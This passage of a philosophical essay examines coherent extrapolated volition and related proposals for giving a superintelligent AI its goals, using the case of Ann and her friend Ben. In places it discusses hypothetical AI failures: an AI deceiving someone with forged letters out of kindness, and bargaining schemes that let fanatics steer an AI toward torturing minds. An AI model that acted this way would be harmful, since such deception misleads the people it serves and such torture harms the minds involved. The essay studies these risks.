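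Whether the AI acts on the wish depends on what other people want. Yudkowsky expects kind wishes to do well, because people who love everyone, as he says Gandhi and Martin Luther King did, have compatible wishes that reinforce each other. Ann loves one person in particular. Her wish that Ben live adds to his own, and normally few people would oppose it. But if Ben and the recluse both need the hospital's only dose of a drug, her wish conflicts with the recluse's, and there may be no agreement for the AI to act on. Doing nothing would not be neutral, since one of them may then die for lack of help.

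Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring about a specific one. Ann's wish that Ben not die would then need less support than a wish, after his death, that the AI recreate him. But later in the same paper he moved his rules about agreement and influence out of the basic design. He came to see them as features of a world people might choose to live in, which the starting procedure should not fix.

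If Ben is alive, his own wishes count, because the AI extrapolates everyone now living. If he has died, he can affect the outcome only through the wishes of people like Ann, unless the living would want the AI to extrapolate the dead too. In Arbital's description of CEV, that decision requires a large majority of extrapolated volitions. If Ben never existed, nobody will have an existence preference for him, though people may want there to be more people, or more people with his sort of humour.

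Counting wishes about other people also gives those who care some power over the people they care about. Yudkowsky considers an AI that follows each individual's volition separately, and worries about what it would do to infants. Parents expect their six-month-old baby to become an adult human, but the baby has no such wish. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's mind might turn the baby into something very strange, and would ignore the parents unless the baby's volition included concern for them. Yudkowsky imagines somebody inspecting the result in advance and seeing "weeping and bereft parents". If the AI extrapolates everyone together, the parents' wishes count from the start.

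He doesn't claim to know that the parents are right, and he allows that a later civilisation might agree with the strange infants. But the example shows why counting Ann's wishes about Ben doesn't always help Ben. If Ben wanted to change himself in a way that would end their friendship, her wish that he stay as he is would count against his wish to change.

### Doing what Ann would want without benefiting her

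Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky gives four reasons for thinking that handing Fred box A would not help him, and all four favour box B. Do they also favour saving Ben for Ann's sake when he is about to drown off his island and she will never hear about it either way?

| Why giving Fred box B helps him | Whether the same is true of saving Ben for Ann |
|---|---|
| He would be happier with it | No, her experience will be the same either way |
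| If he got box A, he would look back and wish he had box B | No, she will never know there is anything to regret |
| He wanted the diamond, and asked for box A only because he guessed wrong | Yes, she wants Ben to be alive |
| He would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was | Yes, she would ask the AI to save Ben if she knew he was in danger |

Hedonists and defenders of the unrestricted view will disagree about whether saving Ben helps Ann. Under CEV, the AI should count her wish either way, though the main reason to save Ben is that he is drowning.

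Arbital treats enjoyment as a fallback for when a person's wishes give no clear answer. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One reasonable way to help is to offer whichever slice they would enjoy most. But giving vegetarians pepperoni because they would like the taste best would not help them. Many vegetarians avoid meat for the sake of animals, and on this view their pleasure doesn't override that concern. The benefactor who sends Ann on holiday when she has begged him to pay for Ben's treatment makes a similar mistake.

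*Position* (2026), a paper on what values to give AI systems, objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", meaning that what humanity would want is always the standard of correctness. It argues for a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no wish, even an extrapolated one, can override. An AI that kept to this floor would not deceive someone out of kindness, whereas an AI following CEV would do so if idealised people would approve of the deception.

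Suppose Ben has drowned, and a fully informed Ann would want her actual self to keep receiving letters from him. An AI following CEV might forge them if other people's volitions did not oppose it, but the floor would prevent this. According to *Position*, honesty belongs in the floor because almost any set of goals is more likely to succeed with it. That reason doesn't depend on the truth being better for Ann, so it leaves open whether the forged letters would be bad for her.

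### Can anything make up for Ben?

Even if the AI can act on Ann's wishes without knowing what her welfare consists in, that question still matters when someone recommends CEV to Ann as good for her, or offers her something in exchange for Ben.

Suppose Ben will die unless he gets a treatment that other people also want. As before, V is Ann's fully informed ranking and W is her own welfare. The figures are invented, and each column has its own scale.

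| What happens | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Ben lives | 20 | 12 |
| Ben dies and Ann gets nothing | 5 | 8 |
| Ben dies and Ann gets wealth, good health and new friends | 11 | 14 |
| Ben dies and the treatment saves his two sons, whom Ann brings up | 22 | 7 |

By W, the wealth, health and friends more than compensate Ann for losing Ben, since her life goes better than if he had lived. By V they don't, and she would refuse the exchange if she were fully informed. Saving the two sons compensates her by V but not by W. She would choose to save them, as Ben presumably would, but her own life goes worse than if Ben had lived, and even worse than if she had only lost him.

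So promising to leave everyone better off is very different from promising to respect what everyone would want. Someone who made only the first promise could let Ben die, make Ann rich, and say they had kept their word. Under CEV, Ann's objection to that exchange would still count. But the AI might let Ben die to save his sons, with Ann's full approval, even though this would not be good for her.

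The unrestricted view removes this difference only in its Life Preferentist form, which is based on the life Ann would prefer. On Desire Satisfactionism, the columns can still differ, because she might come to love a life she would refuse now.

The AI might also try to remove Ann's loss by changing her so that she no longer cared about Ben. Yudkowsky wants the AI to look ahead and change course if people will predictably be horrified by the result. That is a good safeguard against most mistakes, but an Ann who had forgotten Ben would not be horrified. Her attachment is protected because the AI starts from the wishes she has now, including any wish to go on caring about him.

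Even then, CEV doesn't guarantee that Ann will get what she would want. The AI acts on what is common to billions of people, and Yudkowsky notes that the outcome may not match the best decision of any individual. At most, Ann can expect her wishes about Ben to have some influence.

One passage in the 2004 paper bears on whether frustrating such wishes is bad for the person who has them. Yudkowsky worries that 80% of people might be selfish even after extrapolation. They might then vote for a rule that lets people do whatever they like with their own computers, including create and torture innocent minds. He writes that this would disadvantage no voters "except those silly 20% who care about fairness".

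The word "silly" is ironic, but Yudkowsky does describe people as disadvantaged because something they care about goes badly for others, though he isn't offering a theory of welfare. On most restricted views, the rule might not make any voter's own life go worse, since the victims would all be minds without a vote. The rule would be terrible on either view because of what happens to the victims, and a defence of CEV based only on how the voters fared would leave out that harm.

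Some other arguments for CEV don't depend on welfare. Yudkowsky says he is trying not to be a jerk and wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI. Giving both Ann and a stranger a say in the future may be fair to them even if neither ends up better off. A commenter on Arbital's page doubts that equal weight is the obvious way to prevent a fight. He thinks the natural approach, if the aim is to leave nobody with a reason to break the agreement, is to give each person enough influence to keep them in it, and equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator.

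The same commenter points out that growing wealth might end most conflicts between people who just want happy, normal lives, but not between people who care about what happens in the rest of the world, because satisfying any wish about the world takes resources. Wealth is a poor substitute for Ben for the same reason. It can replace much of what Ann got from him, but she also wants something for him.

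### Relying on other people's care

Animals, the dead and people not yet born have no say under CEV. The usual defence is that the people who do have a say will care about them. Ann's love for Ben is a small-scale example of the care they would have to rely on for protection.

Arbital argues that CEV's promise could be quite strong. Vegans, for example, should not need to seize control of the AI to make sure it protects animals. Most people would probably gain very little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. Suppose that 2 people in every 100 oppose a practice with a strength of 100 each, and the other 98 favour it with a strength of 1 each. If the AI adds up these strengths, the opponents win by 200 to 98. But they would lose if the majority's wish were slightly more than twice as strong, so the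 argument depends on most people being nearly indifferent.

People who want to protect animals would also have to use some of their limited influence to do so, according to Arbital, which compares the process to a parliament but now acknowledges a serious flaw in the original version of that model. If Ben were outside the group, Ann would likewise have to use some of her influence on his behalf, leaving less for everything else she wanted.

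Arbital gives three reasons for leaving animals out:

1. We could be wrong that animals matter morally, and including them would build the mistake in. If they do matter, people's extrapolated volitions should recognise this.
2. Extrapolated animals might want very strange things. They might outvote humans and choose to rule as god-emperors over other suffering animals.
3. Some people may not care about animals, and would think it unfair to give animals a say from the start.

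Arbital concedes that the first two arguments could equally support extrapolating only the people who build the AI. The builders could also be wrong to include other people, and might dislike what those people turned out to want. Arbital therefore puts particular weight on the third argument. All living humans are an obvious group to agree on, and animals neither support the project nor get angry at being left out.

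Like animals, babies and members of uncontacted tribes can't support or oppose the project, but Arbital includes them. It argues that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, that these people will be present in the future, that including them keeps the boundary simple, and that their relatives might take offence if the AI ignored them. Animals will be present in the future too, and they have no relatives who could complain, so the case for treating them differently from babies rests largely on the simple boundary and on how people would react.

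The obvious objection is that this protection fails anyone who has no friends. Suppose something threatens a being with a harm of size h. Using the caring weights from before, we can write the support for preventing it as

(k + c₁ + c₂ + …) × h,

where k is 1 if the being's own wishes count and 0 if they don't, and each c is how much one person cares. A dog with two owners who each care with a weight of 0.3 gets support of 0.6h. A stray that nobody cares about gets nothing, however much it suffers. If the dogs' own wishes counted, the figures would be 1.6h and h. The popular dog would still have an advantage, but the stray would no longer depend on having one.

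A defender of Arbital's position can reasonably reply that if each of about eight billion people cared about the stray with a weight of just one billionth, the total would be 8h, much more than its own voice would add. The extrapolated people would also know about every stray, so no animal would lose protection merely because it suffered out of sight. But small benefits to eight billion people also add up. And knowledge would not help if people remained completely indifferent to some kinds of minds even after learning all about them, which seems more likely with insects or unfamiliar digital minds than with dogs.

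Another weakness of protection through others' care is that the friends decide what to protect, however many of them there are. If Ben had no say and Ann wanted above all for him to exist, she might have the AI keep him alive when he was in permanent agony and wanted to die. Many people care about wild animals in a similar way. They want a species or a wilderness to continue, and think less about how the individual animals fare.

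In *CEV*, Tomasik fears that this sort of concern would survive extrapolation, so that people who want to preserve nature, or to spread life through the universe regardless of suffering, would still want to. He also objects that the choice of whose minds to extrapolate is arbitrary, and that anyone who makes it is already putting their own values into the process. He asks why the process should include only living humans, and not animals, the dead or people who might have been born.

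One commenter below his essay is more hopeful. He thinks far more people care about how animals feel than about the beauty of nature's brutality, and care more strongly. People who buy meat from farms where animals live terribly also pass laws against cruelty, which suggests to him that convenience and distance hide a concern that reflection would strengthen. Someone points out in reply that hundreds of organisations work to preserve the environment and almost none work to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Both observations are about people as they are now, so neither is much evidence of what they would want after extrapolation.

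Another commenter argues that CEV is not completely arbitrary, because it rules out many sets of values even though its details are unsettled. He would rather include everyone and let abhorrent wishes disappear or be outweighed by stronger ones, because excluding people would encourage a race to build the AI first.

Online debates about CEV have mostly concerned whose wishes to include and whether they would agree, and less whether losing a friend is a loss to oneself. One exchange under Tomasik's essay comes close to that question. A participant asks why somebody who wants an AI to extrapolate his own values should also want it to extrapolate other people's. Someone answers that one's own values are incoherent, and that other people are often better at bringing about the world one wants. Somebody else says he would prefer his own extrapolated wishes to control the universe.

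Ann has a reason that neither of them mentions, which is that if she cares about Ben, she may want his wishes to count for his sake, even where they differ from hers. An AI that extrapolated only Ann's volition would probably treat Ben well, but only because she loves him, and its treatment of strangers would depend on whether her kindness extended to them.

### Giving everyone who can suffer a say

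In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret makes the same point by imagining that the first superintelligence follows the extrapolated volition of only the chief executive whose laboratory built it, or of only men. After ideal reflection, the executive or the men might care about everyone equally. We would still reject both proposals if we could include everyone, because the people left out would face a serious risk. Moret thinks CEV exposes animals and future digital minds to the same kind of risk, and proposes that the AI extrapolate the volitions of all sentient beings.

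He thinks the risk to them is greater. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and they already inflict enormous suffering on farmed animals for taste. An AI that served only human wishes might spread wild animals to other planets, or run vast numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer. It would be easier to cause suffering on this scale to digital minds than to humans, because copying digital minds would take few resources, it might be unclear whether they were suffering, and they might have no way to resist.

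Many people avoid thinking about how farmed animals live, so present behaviour is weak evidence of what people would want if they knew more. But Moret's argument requires only a non-negligible chance that extrapolated humans would be cruel or indifferent, because the resulting suffering could be so great.

He also uses Arbital's caution about strange animal wishes to argue against its position. If excluding animals matters, then including them must be likely to change what the AI does. So human concern for animals would not by itself give them as much influence as being included. This is right, but it doesn't follow that every such change would be good for animals, since the concern raised on Arbital was that some animals' wishes might harm other animals.

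Moret considers this worry in the case of predators. A lion may want to kill a zebra, but the zebra's wish not to suffer would now also count, and he thinks the wish to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have. This answer is plausible if the AI weighs wishes by their strength and can measure that strength across species. It would be much less reassuring if the AI measured strength badly, or if a huge number of weak wishes could outweigh a few very strong ones.

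A further problem is that an AI trying to satisfy the wishes of everyone who would exist after it acted could create immense numbers of digital minds that wanted something very easy, and satisfy them instead of Ann and Ben. Moret therefore proposes that the AI act at each moment on the wishes of those who already exist, and give new beings a say once they exist. Existing beings would know that new ones would get a say, and could take this into account before agreeing to create anyone.

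Under this rule, whether somebody like Ben ever exists depends only on the wishes of others. Once he exists, his own wishes count, so he no longer needs Ann to represent him. The rule thus treats the friend who never existed very differently from the friend who might die. Moret adopts it to stop the AI from manufacturing easily satisfied minds, not because of any view about what Ben or Ann would lose.

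Ann's wishes might count for much less if the AI extrapolated the wishes of every animal that might be sentient. Humans would then be a small minority, and her wish that Ben live would be weighed against the wishes of a great many fish. Moret would presumably answer that Ben's own strong wish to live also counts, and that humans being outnumbered is no reason to exclude anyone.

Moret is less sure that anyone should try to carry out the proposal. An AI that cared about digital minds might create many of them and then fail to detect their suffering, or an error might reverse its goal so that it maximised what everyone most wanted to avoid. Less ambitious proposals might fail less badly. People who strongly preferred ordinary CEV might also react against an attempt to include animals, and leave the animals worse off. He concludes that there are very strong reasons to include all sentient beings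 if we could do it successfully, but that these reasons may not be decisive in practice.

### How people regard CEV now

Yudkowsky kept CEV as a way to find out what future people want, although people sometimes say he abandoned it almost as soon as he had published it. The paper gives them some grounds, since in it he calls CEV obsolete and says he may scrap the idea entirely in 2005. But he had noticed that he was also using CEV to describe a good future to live in, and he dropped only that use. The AI should stop, or replace CEV with something else, if people would want it to.

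Arbital still describes CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, but only for people who are extremely confident that they can give it a very complicated goal. It warns against trying this with a first advanced AI, because the system would have to carry out an open-ended task on its own and because even "know more" is hard to define without bringing in further values. Arbital suggests starting with an AI limited to particular tasks, and says people could agree in advance to attempt CEV afterwards. In a note he added in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that CEV was probably not a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt at all, even with a long time to think it over.

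Tomasik thought from the beginning that CEV would almost certainly never happen, because armies, companies and governments would give an AI their own values. By 2013 or 2014 he had become more sympathetic to its spirit of compromise, although he was still uneasy about what it might conclude. He reasoned that people who cooperate give up some of what they want so that they don't end up with nothing. Some people who defend CEV today similarly value it as a fair starting point that people with different values could agree on before anyone builds a superintelligence. They don't expect anyone to build CEV soon.

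Recent academic work draws on CEV but also departs from it. *Position* keeps the idea of aiming at better-informed wishes instead of present ones, but objects that CEV can't be used to determine what is correct until somebody has solved the whole problem of extrapolation, whereas people can already check whether an AI is accurate. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls CEV a historical precursor of its own aim of having AI support human flourishing. It does not assume that extrapolating what people want would lead to one coherent result, and it expects many people and systems to pursue many different goals.

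Flourishing is closer to welfare than to volition, so anyone building an AI to support Ann's flourishing must decide how much of it depends on Ben, a question that an AI following CEV could put off. If her flourishing depends partly on his being alive, even when she never hears of him, the AI has a reason to save him for her sake. If it doesn't, the AI would have to save him for his own sake or because she would want it to.

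## Preferences about other people: protection, hostility and separate worlds

If Ann's concern for Ben makes his suffering a loss to her, then Ben's happiness should be a loss to anyone who hates him. On the unrestricted view, a fanatic who wants Ben punished as a heretic is worse off whenever Ben has a good day, even if the fanatic never hears about it. Anyone who finds this absurd has some reason to doubt that Ben's unnoticed drowning harms Ann, since both claims rest on the same premise.

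Coherent extrapolated volition has to deal with the fanatic whichever theory of welfare is right, because the AI starts from what people would want. Fanatics are presumably rare, and reflection might change their minds, but some ways of settling disagreements would give even a few of them great power over the result.

### How a few fanatics could win

Arbital suggested settling disagreements within CEV through an imaginary parliament, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. In Bostrom's proposal, delegates representing each theory negotiate and vote on what the person may do. For CEV, each delegate would instead represent one human being's extrapolated volition, and the delegates would together decide what the AI will do.

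To protect minorities, the delegates must bargain as if the AI will pick one vote at random and obey it, although it will not actually do so. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be slightly nicer if the AI hurt the other 49%. If the majority were certain to win the vote, they would have no reason to compromise, however much the minority dreaded the result, but they would drop the idea if they thought they had a 49% chance of losing.

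Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals would be safe to give a powerful AI, showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) that the same assumption rewards people who want to hurt others. Suppose 1 person in 100 is a fanatic who thinks everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise. The fanatics sincerely want this and aren't bluffing to get a better deal. The figures in the table are invented, and each column has its own scale.

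| What happens | Value to a heretic | Value to a fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes everyone's life go well | 1 | 0 |
| The AI gives the heretics a lesser punishment | −5 | 50 |
| The AI gives the heretics the maximum punishment | −1,000 | 100 |
| A lottery with a 99% chance that everyone's life goes well and a 1% chance of the maximum punishment | −9.01 | 1 |

The lottery is the negotiation baseline, the outcome the delegates assume will follow if they fail to agree. Both sides prefer the lesser punishment to the lottery, so the heretics' delegates agree to vote for that punishment and the AI inflicts it, even though 99 people in 100 would much rather have had the first outcome and there was never going to be a lottery.

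The lesser punishment can be very bad as long as the AI can think of something far worse. If the fanatics wanted nothing worse than an outcome that heretics rate at −50, the baseline would be worth 0.49 to each heretic, and the heretics would reject any deal that left them with less. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) concludes that the more harm someone wants to inflict, the more power he gets over the AI.

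The argument requires fanatics who are willing to settle for less than the maximum punishment. Otherwise there would be no deal to make. Everyone would vote for their own favourite outcome, and the fanatics would presumably lose, since the AI doesn't really draw lots. So the procedure favours people whose hatred is extreme but who will compromise.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to Arbital's page in 2023. He supposes that 1% of people would like to create Hell for everybody else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. In the lottery, the other 99% can then expect

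0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to let the 1% use all the resources in the universe in return for not creating Hell. Yudkowsky calls this more than sufficient reason not to start from such a baseline. He adds that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### Hurting people through those they care about

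In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the AI punishes heretics through their concern for others. For each heretic, it creates 10¹⁵ minds designed to make that heretic care about them as much as possible. It then torments those minds for 10¹⁵ subjective years, but does nothing else to the heretic.

Ann's delegate would give up a great deal to prevent something even worse than this. The delegates bargain over what people want, so it makes no difference to the bargaining whether the suffering of these minds lowers Ann's own welfare or only makes the universe worse by her values. Cederborg points out that his argument works just as well if the person under threat cares only about others, since a clever AI that wanted to hurt that person would find a way to harm whatever they cared about. In this respect, Ann is easier to threaten than someone who cares about nobody, because the AI can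 threaten to harm Ben.

Whatever we say about Ann, the created minds would be the main victims. They would also have no delegates, because they don't exist when the parliament meets.

One commenter on the 2023 post thinks the problem is unlikely to matter in practice, because true fanatics are rare and people who advocate eternal torture are confused and would not endorse it after reflection. Rarity is a weak defence, since a 1% chance of something terrible was enough to decide the bargaining above. The claim about reflection is more promising, but it would have to be true of almost everybody. Cederborg replies that in any population, religious or not, the people most stably determined to hurt others have the advantage. Someone discussing his later post cites a survey in which more than 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with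 them. Survey answers are poor evidence of what people would want after ideal reflection, but these give some reason not to assume that everyone's extrapolated volition would be kind.

The same commenter suggests that minds designed for happiness might be capable of as much happiness as suffering. This would make the threat much weaker. If the worst outcome were only as bad as the best one is good, the baseline would be worth 0.98 to the heretics, and the fanatics could extract at most 0.02 from each of them. But the commenter thinks that evolved beings, like Ann and Ben, are capable of far more suffering than happiness.

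Other ways of combining people's wishes can also give power to very unusual people. One method rescales everyone's preferences to have equal variance across all the options, then adds them up. Cederborg imagines a man for whom one option is good and all the others are equally bad. If there are N options, rescaling puts his favourite about √N units above the rest. For someone who finds half the options good and half bad, the good ones are only 2 units above the bad ones. So if the AI could choose among 10²² possible futures, the man's preference would outweigh those of 50 billion such people. The method would favour single-minded love just as much. If Ann thought every future was worthless except one in which Ben lived in one exact way, she could get that future whatever anybody else wanted.

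### Giving people a say over preferences about themselves

Cederborg traces these problems to a common source. He considers Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence. The AI adopts preferences about Steve from billions of people, and Steve has practically no control over which ones it adopts. Cederborg therefore proposes a rule on which the AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if

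1. the preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being, or
2. Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The rule protects everyone in the group in the same way. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics fails both tests, so their delegates have nothing to threaten anyone with. The rule keeps kind external preferences and lets Steve admit others if he likes, whereas Dworkin proposed ignoring all external preferences.

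An AI that gives people such a say no longer simply does what a group wants, as Cederborg shows with a trivial case. Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants him not to like it, and they feel exactly as strongly as he does. The AI could alter him without side effects, and nobody has any views about autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants would alter Dave, while an AI that gives him a real say over preferences about himself would leave him alone. Similarly, if Ben wanted to change in a way that would end his friendship with Ann, her wish to keep him as he is would no longer count against the change, unless she wanted him to stay the same for his own good.

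Her wish that Ben fare well counts without his permission, but her wish for his company counts only if he would approve, because it is not in itself concern for his well-being. Her wish that he exist might count on either ground. If his life is good and she wants him to live for his sake, that is concern for his well-being. If she wants him to exist because she couldn't bear a world without him, her wish counts only if he would approve, which he probably would as long as he wanted to live.

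Suppose Ben is in permanent agony and doesn't want to go on existing. He would not approve of Ann's wish, and if his life is worse for him than no life at all, keeping him alive is not in his interest. Her wish then fails both tests, which seems right.

The case is harder if Ben has recently gone blind and wants to die, but Ann wants him to live and correctly expects that in two years he would be glad to be alive. Her wish seems to come from concern for his well-being, so it passes the first test even though he objects. His own wish counts too, so hers may not prevail, although a better-informed Ben might agree with her. The wishes of everybody else who loves him could also add weight to hers.

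Whether her wish passes the first test depends on what Ben's well-being consists in. For a hedonist, it passes if the later years would contain enough pleasure, and on Desire Satisfactionism, if they would contain enough satisfied desires. On Life Preferentism, it fails if Ben would still prefer to die when fully informed. So an AI that followed Cederborg's rule would have to settle what is good for people, whereas CEV itself could act on Ann's wishes without doing so. The problem also affects some hostile wishes. An inquisitor may want Ben to suffer for a while because he sincerely believes that this will save Ben's soul. Cederborg says that on essentially any common-sense reading, the rule removes the threat of the maximum punishment. That is plausible for eternal torture, but less clear for the suffering the inquisitor wants, unless extrapolation changes his mind.

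A commenter on the 2023 post suggested a blunter safeguard, under which the AI may not choose any outcome that contains someone who doesn't consent to being there, and people may always end their own lives. This would let Ben leave no matter who wanted him to stay or why. It protects him better if he is in agony, but gives Ann no way to help him if he is wrong about the next two years.

It can also be unclear whether a preference is about Steve. Suppose Steve is planning to kill Ben, and Ann wants the AI to stop him. Her wish expresses concern for Ben, but it is also about Steve, who would not approve of it. Presumably the AI should count her wish for Ben's safety and ignore any further wish that Steve suffer. To do this, it would have to separate her preferences by what they are about, which already proved difficult for restricted views of welfare.

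Another gap is that the rule protects only people whose volitions the AI extrapolates. If Ben never existed, he can neither approve nor object, so the rule doesn't restrict anyone's wishes about creating someone like him. That would suit Ann if she wanted such a person to exist, but a fanatic might want the AI to create new heretics and punish them for their heresy. The rule excludes a wish to hurt Ann by tormenting these minds, but it does not seem to exclude a wish that is only about the minds themselves. If Ann would dread their suffering, the fanatic could use this to bargain with her as before. In his later work, Cederborg describes influence over preferences about oneself as necessary for a safe proposal, but far from sufficient.

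### An AI that makes nobody worse off

Another proposed fix keeps the imaginary lottery but lets delegates vote only for Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence, so that nobody is worse off than they would be in that world. Punishing the heretics would make them worse off, so no delegate could vote for it, and the fanatics could no longer threaten anyone with it.

In a discussion of Cederborg's 2025 post, a commenter argued that such improvements should be available even with a fanatic in the group. In the commenter's example, nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each, and the AI can produce twenty more. Each heretic gains 1 unit of utility for every cake she gets. The fanatic gains 1 for every cake he gets and loses 1 for every cake a heretic gets. If the AI gives each heretic one cake and the fanatic eleven, each heretic gains 1 and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2.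 Everyone is better off, although the commenter admits the division isn't especially fair.

The fanatic gets more than half of the new cakes because he resents what the others get. Suppose more generally that he minds each of their cakes m times as much as he enjoys one of his own, and that the heretics get h of the twenty cakes between them. He gains only if

20 − h > m × h, which means that h < 20/(1 + m).

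In the commenter's example m is 1, so the heretics can get at most nine whole cakes. If m were 3, they could get at most four. The test saves them from torture, but it still gives people a larger share the more they hate others.

Cederborg replies that some people will not accept any trade. He imagines a fanatic who thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that having no AI is better than letting an unethical one determine the fate of the world. If the AI does not punish the heretics, the outcome is worse by the fanatic's values than a world without the AI, and if it does, the heretics are worse off. One such fanatic and one heretic who objects to being punished are enough to rule out every option, and a population of billions would probably include both.

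The commenter then suggested comparing each option with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing, so that the fanatic couldn't object to its existence alone. Cederborg answered that another fanatic might see nothing unethical in an AI that never acts, and would therefore prefer an idle AI to one that helped people without punishing heretics. The commenter found this objection less convincing, but agreed that there is very likely no Pareto improvement when some people simply want others to suffer.

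People can object absolutely without being hateful. In another of Cederborg's examples, two men are devoted to different periods of ancient Egyptian religion. Builders once used the stones of an older temple to build a newer one, which was later destroyed. One man thinks any powerful AI must use the stones to rebuild the older temple, and the other thinks it must rebuild the newer one. The AI could easily grant either wish, but not both. If each man would rather have no AI than one that rebuilt the wrong temple, nothing the AI does can satisfy the test.

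All of this assumes that someone is worse off whenever an outcome is worse by that person's values. If "worse off" instead means that the person's own life goes worse, the test is easier to pass. The heretics' happiness need not make the fanatic's own life go worse, so he may lose his veto. On Parfit's Success Theory, however, a fanatic who had devoted his life to punishing heretics would still be worse off if they were happy, because he would have failed at something he cared about.

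But this change also weakens Ann's power to block a universe without Ben. That makes little practical difference if he is alive and wants to live, since losing a good life would make him worse off and he could block that universe himself. If he has died or never existed, Ann usually can't use either version of the test to demand a universe that includes him. He is also missing from the world without superintelligence, so leaving him out makes nobody worse off than they would be there. Her veto matters most when Ben can't or won't use his own, for example because the test ignores his interests or he has chosen to stop existing. The table covers the last case.

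| What "worse off" means | Can the fanatic block an AI that spares the heretics? | Can Ann block a universe that Ben has chosen to leave? |
|---|---|---|
| The person would rank the outcome lower if fully informed | Yes | Yes, if she would still want him to stay |
| The person has a less pleasant life | Only if knowing about it makes him miserable and nothing makes up for this | Only if her grief and lost pleasure outweigh whatever else she gains |
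| Fewer of the person's preferences about his or her own life come true, allowing for their strength | Usually not | Only if losing the friendship outweighs whatever else she gains |

Whichever measure of welfare the test uses, the AI might therefore satisfy it by compensating Ann. In the earlier example, Ben's death lowered her welfare by 4 units, and wealth, good health and new friends then raised it by 6, so she counts as better off and has no veto. But she ranks the exchange as a bad one, and she can refuse it if the test uses her own ranking instead.

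If she could refuse, Ben couldn't leave without her agreement. Her veto might be the only thing keeping him alive if he were a being whose interests the test ignored, but it would also force him to go on living if he were in agony and wanted to die.

### A world for each person

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes avoiding the need to combine people's values by having a superintelligent AI run a separate simulated universe for each person. The AI would keep adjusting each universe to fit that person's own extrapolated volition. The other people in it could be characters with no experience of their own, like those in a video game, so a fanatic could punish simulated heretics without hurting anyone.

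Yampolskiy claims that separate worlds are strictly better for all possible agents except those who want other agents' worlds to suit them less well. That exception covers a fanatic who insists on punishing real heretics, but not Ann, who wants to be with the real Ben and wishes nobody ill.

Her wishes that Ben exist and do well should be easy to satisfy, since he can flourish in a universe designed for him. But she loses his company unless they share a universe, and giving everyone a separate one would cut her off from all her friends.

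Her universe could contain an imitation of Ben, which a hedonist would accept as readily as the undetected twin. But if the imitation has no experience, it can't care about her, so it is even further from being a friend than a living duplicate. Yampolskiy thinks it is probably desirable for users to "forget" that they are in a simulation, so that they don't feel that nobody else is real. Ann would then think the imitation was Ben, and she would be as deceived as if she treasured the forged letters. If her universe follows her extrapolated volition, the AI shouldn't make her forget unless a fully informed Ann would want it to. Yampolskiy leaves open how living in a "fake" world would affect people's well-being, even if they couldn't tell that it was fake.

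He does allow people to visit one another's universes, or to share one if they can accept a common set of values. A shared universe would suit each person less well than a private one, so he thinks it should include a "divorce" option. Ann can therefore spend time with the real Ben as long as he also wants to, much as in friendship now.

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) similarly gives people control over places that don't overlap. Each person has an AI advocate that works out what they would want and builds them a personal utopia, and people can pool their resources to live together. Basic rules forbid unwanted torture and the use of one's utopia as a weapon. Roko admits that preferences about the whole universe cause difficulties, but thinks they matter less to people than the wish to have, say, a volcano lair of their own. This may be true of many people, but Ann might care much more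 about what happens to Ben than about the design of her own utopia.

In a comment on the proposal, Cederborg argues that separate worlds would not keep people safe from one another. Suppose a fanatic's advocate wants to punish Steve, but the rules forbid it to torture anyone or to create a mind that would not enthusiastically consent to being created. It could still create OldSteve, the person Steve might have become in other circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents, but he suffers horribly because of how his mind works. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself. If he didn't, the advocate would have designed some other mind whose suffering would horrify him. To hurt Ann, it could presumably create a suffering version of Ben.

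Cederborg supposes that Steve never finds out about OldSteve, so the plan does Steve no harm if the experience requirement is true. OldSteve suffers whichever theory is right, which is good reason to forbid the plan even if it doesn't affect Steve's welfare.

Roko's response is a "cosmic block", which would let people prevent other utopias from knowing about them. The fanatic's advocate could not set out to punish Steve if it didn't know he existed. A commenter had already suggested something similar for the parliamentary version of CEV, where people could have all knowledge of their existence deleted from other minds. Cederborg objects that a thorough deletion would also have to remove everyone's memories of conversations about the blocked person. Two friends who once quarrelled over him might no longer know why they had almost stopped speaking.

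If Ben used such a block against Ann, she would lose thirty years of memories, as she would if she took the drug that erases him. Her advocate would then extrapolate the wishes of someone who had never heard of Ben. Her existence preference would be gone before the advocate could count it, so it would never be weighed against anyone else's wishes.

Roko also suggests that people could stop a process they object to in another utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses. Both amounts would then be destroyed. Ann could use this to end the suffering of a copy of Ben, if she knew about it and had enough resources. But Cederborg points out that ten people who needed few resources for themselves could use the same mechanism to kill nine people they disliked, while giving up almost nothing they cared about.

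James oofou, another commenter on the proposal, doubts that people would want to share their utopias with other humans. He thinks hardly anyone would choose to spend long periods with ordinary people rather than with companions made specially for them. If he is right about Ann, she would lose little by living in a separate world. But she is attached to Ben in particular, so she might enjoy such a companion's conversation more than Ben's and still want to see Ben.

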